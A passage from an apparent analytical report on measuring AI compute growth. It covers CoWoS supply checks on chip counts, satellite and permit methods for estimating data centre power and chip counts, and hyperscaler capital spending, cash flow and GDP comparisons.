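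A check against world totals would not have revealed the Trainium2 error either. The overcount for 2025, about 900,000 chips, would have raised the four designers' calculated share of CoWoS from 87% to about 93%, which is still possible. Morgan Stanley's forecast was more useful because it covered the packaging set aside for Amazon alone.

Supply limits should override a revenue-based chip count if the count would require more than a full year's supply, even after allowing for generous yields, existing stocks and outside packaging firms. An estimate of a single designer's packaging allocation should also override the count if the count's inputs are weak, as Amazon's were. Nvidia's revenue is much stronger evidence, so if the two estimates conflict for Nvidia, the packaging estimate is more likely to be wrong.

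Estimates of Nvidia's 2026 GPU output based on wafers and on revenue conflict. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026. At 16 packages per wafer and a 98% yield, that is 9.3 million GPUs, whereas the estimate from Nvidia's revenue is about 6.5 million. But the bank expected most of the wafers to go to Rubin, and if Rubin's package is large enough that only 12 fit on a wafer, the wafer-based estimate falls to 7 million.

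## Measuring data centre construction from satellite images and permits

Analysts use satellite images and permits to measure the data centres where AI chips are installed. The images don't show the chips, so analysts estimate a site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to its computing equipment, and then calculate how many chips that power could run. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads.

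### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then uses satellite images to find the exact location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Searches sometimes reveal other data centres nearby. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, the researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

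A data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory from above, so analysts look for three kinds of equipment. Cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls and have no fans. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables, though in China and the Gulf it may be indoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

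Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, which is small enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting cooling fans requires pixels of about 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so analysts tend to follow a site with free images and buy a few sharp ones at important moments.

### Dating each building

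Large sites open one building at a time, so each building needs its own opening date. The visible stages are land clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, walls, and then power and cooling equipment. The last step, testing the equipment and starting it up, is mostly invisible.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows how analysts date that last step. Land clearing for the first two of the Texas site's eight buildings began in May 2024. An image from 26 September 2025 showed cars parked neatly beside Building 1 and construction vehicles still around Building 2. The developer, Crusoe, announced days later that the first phase was live, so Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 opened around the date of the image.

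A building that looks finished may still be weeks from opening. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but in late April Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI therefore dates the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. It estimates an opening date of 1 November for Buildings 7 and 8. Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had in September, and Epoch AI assumes that Building 3 opened seven months later. But its late May date for Building 3 makes the gap eight months, which would move the estimate for Buildings 7 and 8 to late November.

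Construction images can also expose inaccurate announcements. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and a free satellite image from the day before confirms it. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that part of the foundations was still missing that month and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

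An estimate for Abilene based on satellite images was corrected using a company statement, while images of Ajman showed that the company's account was wrong. Images are better evidence of construction progress, but a specific statement from the chips' owner is better evidence that the computers are running.

### Reading permits

In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Sixty generators of 3 MW, for example, would provide 180 MW of backup power. If they are meant to keep the whole building running during a blackout, the building's total power capacity is also roughly 180 MW. But some operators install much less backup, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest sites.

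Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. They are the best source for what a company intends to build, but it may build less or more than that. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, though xAI had been offered permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

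### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much computing equipment a site can run. Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. The model estimates the capacity of a unit from its type and from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. The next steps are:

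IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that cooling equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is usually a site's total energy use over a period divided by the energy its computing equipment used. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE compares capacities instead, and is usually higher because a site needs enough cooling for its hottest days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has evidence about the site.

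### A one-gigawatt site

Suppose an image shows 600 air-cooled chillers, each has a modelled cooling capacity of 2 MW, and the cooling overhead is 1.2. The chillers can remove 1,200 MW of heat, so the site has 1,000 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, its facility power is 1,400 MW.

The number of chips is then:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking inside the AI servers, and IT overhead for computing equipment outside them. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 and multiplies it by server overhead to get 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 rack. It uses the same figure for non-Nvidia chips, and the table applies it to every chip for simplicity.

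| Chip | Power per chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 1 GW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1,218 W | 821,000 | 0.82 million |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 2,088 W | 479,000 | 1.21 million |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 2,436 W | 411,000 | 1.04 million |
| TPU v7 | 1,000 W | 1,740 W | 575,000 | 1.34 million |
| Trainium2 | 500 W | 870 W | 1,149,000 | 0.75 million |

The same gigawatt can therefore supply 0.75 to 1.34 million H100e, depending on the chip. The GB300 provides fewer H100e per gigawatt than the older GB200 because it uses more power for the same 8-bit speed. If the operator hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of TPU v6e and v7.

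Only part of a facility's power reaches its IT equipment. If a company announces a "1 GW campus" and means facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves 714 MW for computing, enough for about 293,000 GB300s, or 740,000 H100e. Such announcements also often give the power of the finished campus, which may be years away.

When a company discloses how many chips a site has, multiplying that number by server power per chip and by the IT overhead gives an estimate of the site's IT power. Epoch AI trusts this method more than counting fans. For SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on the company's stock-market filing, which describes a cluster of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW of "compute power". If that means server power, each chip accounts for 2,000 W, or 2,280 W with the IT overhead. A gigawatt of IT power would then support 439,000 GB300s, 7% more than in the table.

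### How close the estimates come

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from the towers and their fans. A permit lists the towers' nominal flow as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's conversion, every three gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, which gives a capacity of 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

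This supports the estimate of cooling capacity, but not the conversion to IT power. In Epoch AI's timeline, the Omaha site's IT power rose from 79 MW to 158 MW during 2024, an increase much smaller than the load the towers on that one building could cool. The operator may have installed spare towers or left room for later equipment. An analyst who converted all of the cooling capacity into chips could badly overestimate the number of chips.

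Epoch AI has six sources on power for the whole Abilene site, including company reports and its own cooling and chip models. These put facility power at 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW, or 103 MW of IT power. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that the customer had received six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. But Crusoe, the developer, had already reported 103 MW per building, so Oracle's statement confirms Crusoe's figure rather than an independent estimate from images.

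At Colossus 2, physical evidence can be compared with a company's figures. In mid-2026, the site's cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW of IT power and its gas turbines about 900 MW. The clusters in the stock-market filing added up to 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW with the IT overhead, so both physical estimates were within about 10% of the filing-based figure. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a revision on 27 November from 946 MW to 1,246 MW, an increase of 32%. The revision put the site first by power capacity, whereas three weeks earlier Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had placed it second, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

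The worst known mistake came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the large fans of air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and its model estimated 1.5 GW. Air-cooled condensers remove less heat for their size because they don't evaporate water. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists 369 MW for the part of the site in operation by July 2026. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was implausible for a building of that size. A twofold error at an ordinary site would be harder to spot.

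Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Its researchers had tuned the model using those same cases, so errors at new sites may be larger. They expect an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 1 GW, that range is 714 MW to 1.4 GW. If the errors at the 99 sites were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the combined total would probably be within about 5% of the true value. An error in an assumption shared by all the sites, such as the cooling overhead, would not cancel.

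The Federation of American Scientists also used images to estimate power capacity at the first Colossus site. A local utility said that a planned substation there would supply 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, so the Federation inferred another 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcements. Its report is not fully independent of Epoch AI, because the report's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database. The report cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who were more sceptical and argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about a site's power use or the number or type of its chips. The later checks answer their objection fairly well for power capacity, but they are still right about chips, because every chip count depends on a disclosure or an assumption about what the owner bought.

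### What images and permits miss

Epoch AI generally includes US sites only if they will reach about 100 MW of IT power, and uses a lower threshold abroad. It also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Smaller data centres are numerous, and some occupy ordinary commercial buildings that are hard to pick out in satellite images.

Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on it. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead relies on roofs, generators and permits for Amazon's Indiana campus. It assumes, as a rule of thumb, that a building opens five months after its roof is complete. By that rule, the first seven buildings opened by June 2025, which fits Amazon's October count of nearly 500,000 chips there. Epoch AI added another four months for two later buildings whose generators and cooling were unfinished.

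Images rarely show who is using a site, and rental contracts are often secret. Computing power is harder to estimate when the tenant is unknown, because the choice of chip usually depends on the company. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected 3.5 million H100e for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, without naming an owner or user of the chips.

Future capacity is the least certain part of the data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power can be converted to facility power and compared with this forecast, using a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, 1.43 for Abilene and 1.4 for the rest.

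| Site | Forecast date | Date in later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026 | Still about 890 MW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Still about 950 MW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five were late, three of them by two to four months. The forecast was more accurate about size. In the forecast, Colossus 2 was the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and the current estimate is 1.475 million.

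Plans for more distant dates slip further. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin by late 2027. The site's page now projects 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is about 3.2 GW in total, so the projected date has changed more than the projected size. A site's user can also change during construction. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI abandoned an expansion at Abilene, and it later listed Microsoft as the expansion's user.

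### How much of the world the database covers

To estimate its coverage, Epoch AI compares the sites it tracks with its separate estimate of chip sales:

coverage = H100e operating at tracked sites ÷ H100e sold up to three months earlier

Epoch AI put coverage at 26% by comparing the 5.2 million H100e at tracked sites at the end of March 2026 with the 20.2 million that companies had sold through the end of 2025. The three-month gap allows for installation. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The missing sites would have about a quarter as much computing power as the tracked ones at the top of that interval, and more than twice as much at the bottom.

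The March figure depends heavily on the lag because the world's stock has been growing by about 27% a quarter. The figure would have been about 20% with no lag and about 33% with a six-month lag.

The numerator and denominator also rely partly on the same data. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the chips SpaceXAI owns on its analysis of the company's data centres, and its estimate for Amazon relies partly on site data too. A site overcount like the one behind the Trainium2 error would therefore raise both the numerator and the denominator, and readers couldn't detect it from the coverage figure. To avoid circular reasoning when it assigns chips to sites, Epoch AI uses only the ownership estimates that don't depend on its site data.

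Coverage was about 15% in November 2025, when the database contained 13 US sites, and has risen mainly because researchers have added sites. The database's total therefore can't show how fast the world is building, since adding an old site increases the total as much as opening a new one. If the missing sites get as much computing power from a megawatt as the tracked ones, dividing the total of 15.7 GW by the 46% coverage gives a rough estimate of 34 GW of IT power worldwide, with a range of 20 to 52 GW. Actual electricity use is lower, because data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI.

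### The largest single site

Incomplete coverage matters less for a series that tracks only the largest site, because a record-breaking data centre is hard to miss. One outside the United States, where coverage is thinner, could still go unnoticed, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. The largest site is also not necessarily the largest machine for training one model, because Epoch AI combines buildings with the same owner or operator if they are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network links them.

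In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. In September, it found that the record for IT power had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months. Computing power per megawatt at record sites has therefore grown about 43% a year (3.3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.43). On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in computing power came from building larger sites and the rest from more efficient chips.

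SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites show much the same improvement. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100e per megawatt in February 2025, and Colossus 2 had about 1,175 in June 2026, an increase of 45% a year. Epoch AI's current figures for the five largest sites show that the choice of chip matters as much as its age.

| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
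| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing power, because it runs on Trainium2s.

Both trends come from few data points, ten for computing power and six for IT power. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and sizes to reflect its uncertainty, the growth rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year for computing power and from 1.5 to 2.9 for IT power. The ranges overlap, so the 43% is only a rough estimate. Epoch AI has also revised some of the points since. The June analysis listed Prometheus at a record 760,000 H100e in May 2026, but by November Epoch AI had cut its estimate for the site to 536,000, before new buildings raised it to 770,000. The computing power trend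 has still held up. Extended to late November 2026, it gives a record of about 1.4 million H100e, close to the current estimate for Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's projections suggest that the power record may grow more slowly. The three sites it expects to set records in 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts, and a line fitted to the projected records grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. It has since raised its projection for one of the three, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, from 1,632 MW to 2,064 MW, still well below the trend. A company could also set a record in 2028 at a site where it has not yet broken ground, since Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in under 16 months.

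Computing power could stay on trend even if electrical capacity falls behind, but only if the next chips are much more efficient. Epoch AI projects 5.2 million H100 equivalents for Hyperion, or about 2,540 per megawatt, which is more than twice the current figure for Colossus 2.

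## Measuring capital spending by the companies that buy the chips

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $210 billion on long-lived assets (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Listed companies have to report capex every quarter, so measuring it takes much less guesswork than counting chips. But each company defines capex differently, and none reports AI spending separately.

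### How each company defines capex

The usual starting point is the cash flow statement's line for purchases of property and equipment, which records the cash a company paid for them during the quarter. Epoch AI extracts this figure from the machine-readable tags in US filings, using a different tag for Amazon, and matches each of Oracle's fiscal quarters to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. It uses cash payments so that it can compare spending with the cash coming in. It has previously used a broader measure that adds new finance leases.

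A finance lease is a rental that the accounts treat as a purchase on credit. If a company takes a 20-year finance lease on a $10 billion data centre, Microsoft's method adds about $10 billion to capex when the lease begins. Meta's method counts only the principal repayments, which average $125 million a quarter. Alphabet counts only cash purchases, so the lease would add nothing to its capex.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Growth in a year | What the figure includes |
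|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7B | 118% | Purchases and finance leases |
| Alphabet | $51.4B | 114% | Cash purchases |
| Microsoft | $45.2B | 30% | Purchases and new finance leases |
| Meta | $34.9B | 80% | Cash purchases and principal repaid on finance leases |
| Total | $210.2B | 84% | |

Most of these figures match the companies' own results. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives $51.355 billion for Alphabet, taken from the company's release, and *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) gives $34.91 billion for Meta.

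Amazon's figure depends on how capital spending is defined. 鲍 reports a lower figure, $75.9 billion, probably because it leaves out finance leases and subtracts incentives and the proceeds of equipment sales. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65% of the larger figure. Counting only the AWS portion of Amazon's spending would lower the four-company total to $183 billion and its growth to 76%.

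Microsoft's 30% capex growth looks slow partly because of how the company defines capex. According to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (Cailian Press, 2026), Microsoft said its cash payments grew faster than its capex because of payment timing and a smaller share of finance leases. About 75% of capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. A year earlier, the share was half and total capex was $34.9 billion. Spending on short-lived assets therefore nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. This growth rate is more useful than the 30% figure for estimating chip purchases.

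### Capacity on other companies' books

A hyperscaler can also rent computing power without recording capex. In July 2026 Alphabet's managers described renting outside capacity, such as SpaceX's, as a costly short-term way to serve large customers, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). If the contract is an ordinary rental, SpaceX records the capex for that capacity.

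Joint ventures split the spending between several companies. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. Meta has agreed to invest its share of $8.2 billion and to lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. The other $32.8 billion is its partners' share, so a series covering only the four companies would miss it during construction. If Meta later records the leases as finance leases, a series that also includes the partners would count the same buildings twice.

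Alphabet's capex also excludes the TPU systems it plans to sell, which it holds as inventory. Its total inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, and the company linked the recent build-up to TPU sales. A customer that buys one of these systems counts the cost as its own capex.

### Guidance for 2026 and 2027

Guidance is what a company tells investors it expects to spend. Fitzgerald's figures show how it changed during 2026:

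| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200B | $220B | $220B |
| Alphabet | $175–185B | $195–205B | $195–205B |
| Microsoft | over $140B (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175B | $170B |
| Meta | $115–135B | $130–145B | $135–145B |
| Total | over $640B | $720–745B | $720–740B |

Microsoft's cut shows why guidance can't replace figures for actual spending. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, attributed the lower quarterly figure to third parties delivering capacity late, and said that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which begin when the landlord hands over the capacity. A late handover can therefore reduce Microsoft's capex for the quarter even if the landlord has already paid for the building. The $5 billion will probably appear in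 a later period, so the cut is poor evidence that Microsoft wants fewer chips.

Amazon's guidance may be too low. The four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September. Alphabet accounted for $132 billion of that and Meta for $86 billion, so Amazon and Microsoft spent the other $297 billion. Their guidance adds up to $390 billion, which leaves $93 billion for the fourth quarter. Microsoft alone expects to spend more than $50 billion, so Amazon would have to cut its spending from $78.7 billion in the third quarter to $43 billion or less to meet its guidance. Fitzgerald's figures include finance leases, while Amazon's guidance covers cash capex, which explains a little of the gap. Amazon may also have made some large payments in the third quarter. If it spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the four-company total for 2026 would be about $755–775 billion.

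Outside forecasts have also been too low. The Next Web (2026) cites figures compiled by Reuters showing that Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 AI capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Forecasts are hard to compare because they cover different companies and periods. FactSet (2026) expected the five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, to spend more than $690 billion in fiscal 2026, less than the October guidance for four of them. Microsoft's and Oracle's fiscal years ended in mid-2026, so the FactSet total includes several months of 2025, when spending was lower.

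None of the four has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows hyperscaler capex rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027. Growth would slow from 87% in 2026 to 42% in 2027, and spending would then stay nearly flat until 2030. The forecasts for later years deserve little weight, given how far the 2026 consensus moved in six months.

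Signed contracts are stronger evidence than remarks to investors. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing and another $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not started. The purchase commitments equal more than four and a half years of capex at the 2026 rate. But they include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and some run past 2031, so they don't give a figure for 2027 either.

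### From dollars to gigawatts

Analysts can estimate computing capacity from capital spending by removing the spending that isn't for AI, dividing the rest by the cost per gigawatt of data centre capacity, and multiplying by the computing power that a gigawatt can run. Epoch AI puts the cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. The cost is typically lower per gigawatt of facility power, at $30 billion, because part of that power runs the cooling.

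Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment looks reasonable for a data centre that uses Nvidia chips. A gigawatt of IT power can run about 411,000 GB300s, which would cost $17.8 billion at $43,200 each, leaving about $8 billion for networks and other equipment. Computing equipment makes up 68% of Epoch AI's estimated total cost, close to the roughly 65% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending that went to servers and networking in the third quarter.

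Dividing the $730 billion midpoint of the 2026 guidance by $38 billion gives 19.2 GW. This is better read as an upper bound, for several reasons:

- Some of the money is not for AI. D'Innocenzio notes that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites, and all four companies buy ordinary servers. In December 2025 IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put the AI share of the big five's 2026 spending at roughly 75%.
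- Some equipment replaces old machines. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets includes replacements for servers and networking equipment at the end of their lives.
- Companies pay for buildings before they fill them. If they spend the $12 billion a year early, and next year's new capacity is 50% larger than this year's, each gigawatt opened this year coincides with $26 billion of equipment and $18 billion of construction. The $730 billion would then correspond to 16.6 GW.
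- Equipment has become dearer. Epoch AI uses the same cost for every year because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, but Yicai (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, reports that higher memory and storage costs were part of Microsoft's latest capex.

The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The last row covers the opposite case, in which companies rent all their buildings and spend their capex only on equipment.

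| Assumption | Spending | Cost per GW | New IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guidance goes to AI | $730B | $38B | 19.2 GW |
| 75% goes to AI | $548B | $38B | 14.4 GW |
| 75% goes to AI, equipment costs 20% more | $548B | $43B | 12.7 GW |
| 75% goes to AI, all buildings rented | $548B | $26B | 21.1 GW |

In-house chips also lower the cost. At Epoch AI's price of $12,000 per chip, the 575,000 TPU v7s that a gigawatt can run would cost Google $6.9 billion, about $11 billion less than the GB300s. So a company that mostly installs its own chips in rented buildings could exceed the 19.2 GW limit.

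The figure of 19 GW for the four companies together still looks too high. Nvidia's revenue implies sales of about 6.5 million GPUs to all buyers worldwide in 2026, which would need about 16 GW of IT power if all were GB300s. The four companies would have to install a great many of their own chips to reach 19 GW.

Capex is an even poorer measure of computing power, because computing power also depends on the choice of chip. The 14.4 GW in the second row could power the equivalent of 10.8 million H100s if all the chips were Trainium2s, 15.0 million if they were GB300s, or 19.3 million if they were TPU v7s.

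### One dollar in four sets of accounts

Suppose a cloud company pays Nvidia $1 for part of a GB300 and rents it to an AI developer. If high-bandwidth memory costs $15 per gigabyte, it accounts for about 10 cents of Nvidia's price. If memory is 63% of component costs, as Epoch AI estimated for late 2025, about 6 cents pays for wafers and packaging, mostly from TSMC. TSMC uses part of that to recover what it spent on factories, and that spending belongs in a separate series on chip makers' investment. Suppose also that the developer pays 30 cents a year in rent for six years. The rent covers electricity, staff and the cloud company's profit as well as the chip.

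| Record | Amount in the first year |
|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue | $0.06 |
| Nvidia's revenue | $1.00 |
| Cloud company's capex | $1.00 |
| AI developer's rental bill | $0.30 |
| Sum | $2.36 |

Adding these records would give $2.36 of AI spending in the first year and $3.86 after six years of rent, but the cloud company bought only $1.00 of hardware. Nvidia's dollar of revenue is the same dollar as the cloud company's capex. TSMC's 6 cents is already included in Nvidia's price, and the rent gradually repays the cloud company for the hardware.

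There are two ways to avoid this. One is to count only the final purchase, which gives $1.00. The other is to count what each company adds, which is its revenue minus its payments to suppliers. If Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, it adds 75 cents, and TSMC, the memory makers and the other suppliers add the remaining 25 cents, so the total is again $1.00.

Herrera reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, or about $7 billion a year. Adding this commitment to Microsoft's capex would count much of the same hardware twice. Alphabet's filing lists $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Alphabet pays only if the tenants fail to, and the owners record the construction cost, so the guarantees don't belong in an investment total.

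### Comparing capex with official statistics

US national accounts don't list AI spending separately, so economists have to infer it from broader categories. Epoch AI explains in its notes on data centres' share of GDP that it starts with the Bureau of Economic Analysis' figures for investment in computers, projects their 2015–2022 trend as a share of GDP, and attributes anything above the trend to AI. It then adds the Census Bureau's figures for data centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment.

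The construction figures cover the buildings but not the servers inside. In Epoch AI's cost model, construction is less than a third of a data centre's cost, so construction statistics alone would miss most of the investment. The trend method fills that gap, but it is accurate only if ordinary computer purchases stay on their earlier trend. If companies cut back on office computers to pay for AI, for example, the method will understate AI investment.

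The networking estimate matters less because it comes to less than 0.1% of US GDP. Epoch AI uses the revenue and market share of one supplier, Arista, to estimate that the global market for Ethernet switches in data centres was about $36 billion a year in late 2025. It assigns 70% of this, or $25 billion, to the United States.

Epoch AI puts all computing infrastructure, including ordinary computing, at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. The original summary of *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gave about 1.5% for the total and about 0.8% for the AI-related part.

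Company accounts give a larger number. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, counts about $150 billion of capex by the four companies and Oracle in the same quarter, or about 2% of US GDP. By comparison, 0.8% of GDP is about $60 billion. Much of the difference is due to capex outside the United States. If the US share was 70%, the figure Epoch AI uses for networking, US capex was $105 billion, or 1.4% of GDP. This matches Epoch AI's total exactly, but partly by luck, since the capex includes Amazon's warehouses and the official statistics include other companies' computers.

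A share of GDP is also different from a contribution to growth. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. The contribution would have been larger without imports of AI equipment. A $40,000 GPU from Taiwan adds $40,000 to US investment, but the accounts subtract the same amount as an import, so buying it adds nothing to GDP. The purchase still adds computing power, so capex is a better guide to capacity than the contribution to GDP growth.

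### Capex against operating cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before investment. Subtracting cash capex from it gives free cash flow. Using data through the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI found that the five companies' capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. Extending both trends, it expected capex to overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter. Starting the trends earlier or adjusting for seasonality moves the expected date by about a quarter.

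| Company | Crossover on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past | Not in Fitzgerald's count |
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1B |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −$2.1B |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | Positive |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than the trend implied. Most of Alphabet's shortfall came from two one-off items, a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion spent on inventory. Without them, its free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion, so capex had still caught up with operating cash flow sooner than expected.

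Amazon's gap is larger. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) gives its operating cash flow over the previous 12 months as $168.3 billion and its free cash flow as −$42.4 billion, which implies capital spending of $210.7 billion. A year earlier, its free cash flow was $14.8 billion. Fitzgerald's total free cash flow for all four companies over 12 months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier.

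The companies remain profitable because they have not yet deducted most of this spending from their profits. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation. Depreciation was 49% higher than a year earlier and will keep rising as the new equipment goes into service.

Borrowing and share sales now cover part of the cost. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, more than four times its cash shortfall. The Decoder reports that Alphabet had earlier raised $85 billion in equity, and that Amazon had sold bonds. FactSet also lists large leases as a source of funding. Leases complicate the measurement because free cash flow doesn't subtract the value of a new finance lease. A company that leases a data centre therefore reports more free cash flow than one that buys the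 same building, even though it has committed to years of payments.

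## Measuring R&D and factory investment by the chip makers

Chip makers have to spend earlier than hyperscalers, whose capex pays for chips that already exist or soon will. Chip makers' factory investment largely determines how many chips the industry can make two or three years later, and their R&D affects how much computing each chip can do. Company accounts give reliable totals for both, but only part of the money is for AI.

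### Spending on factories

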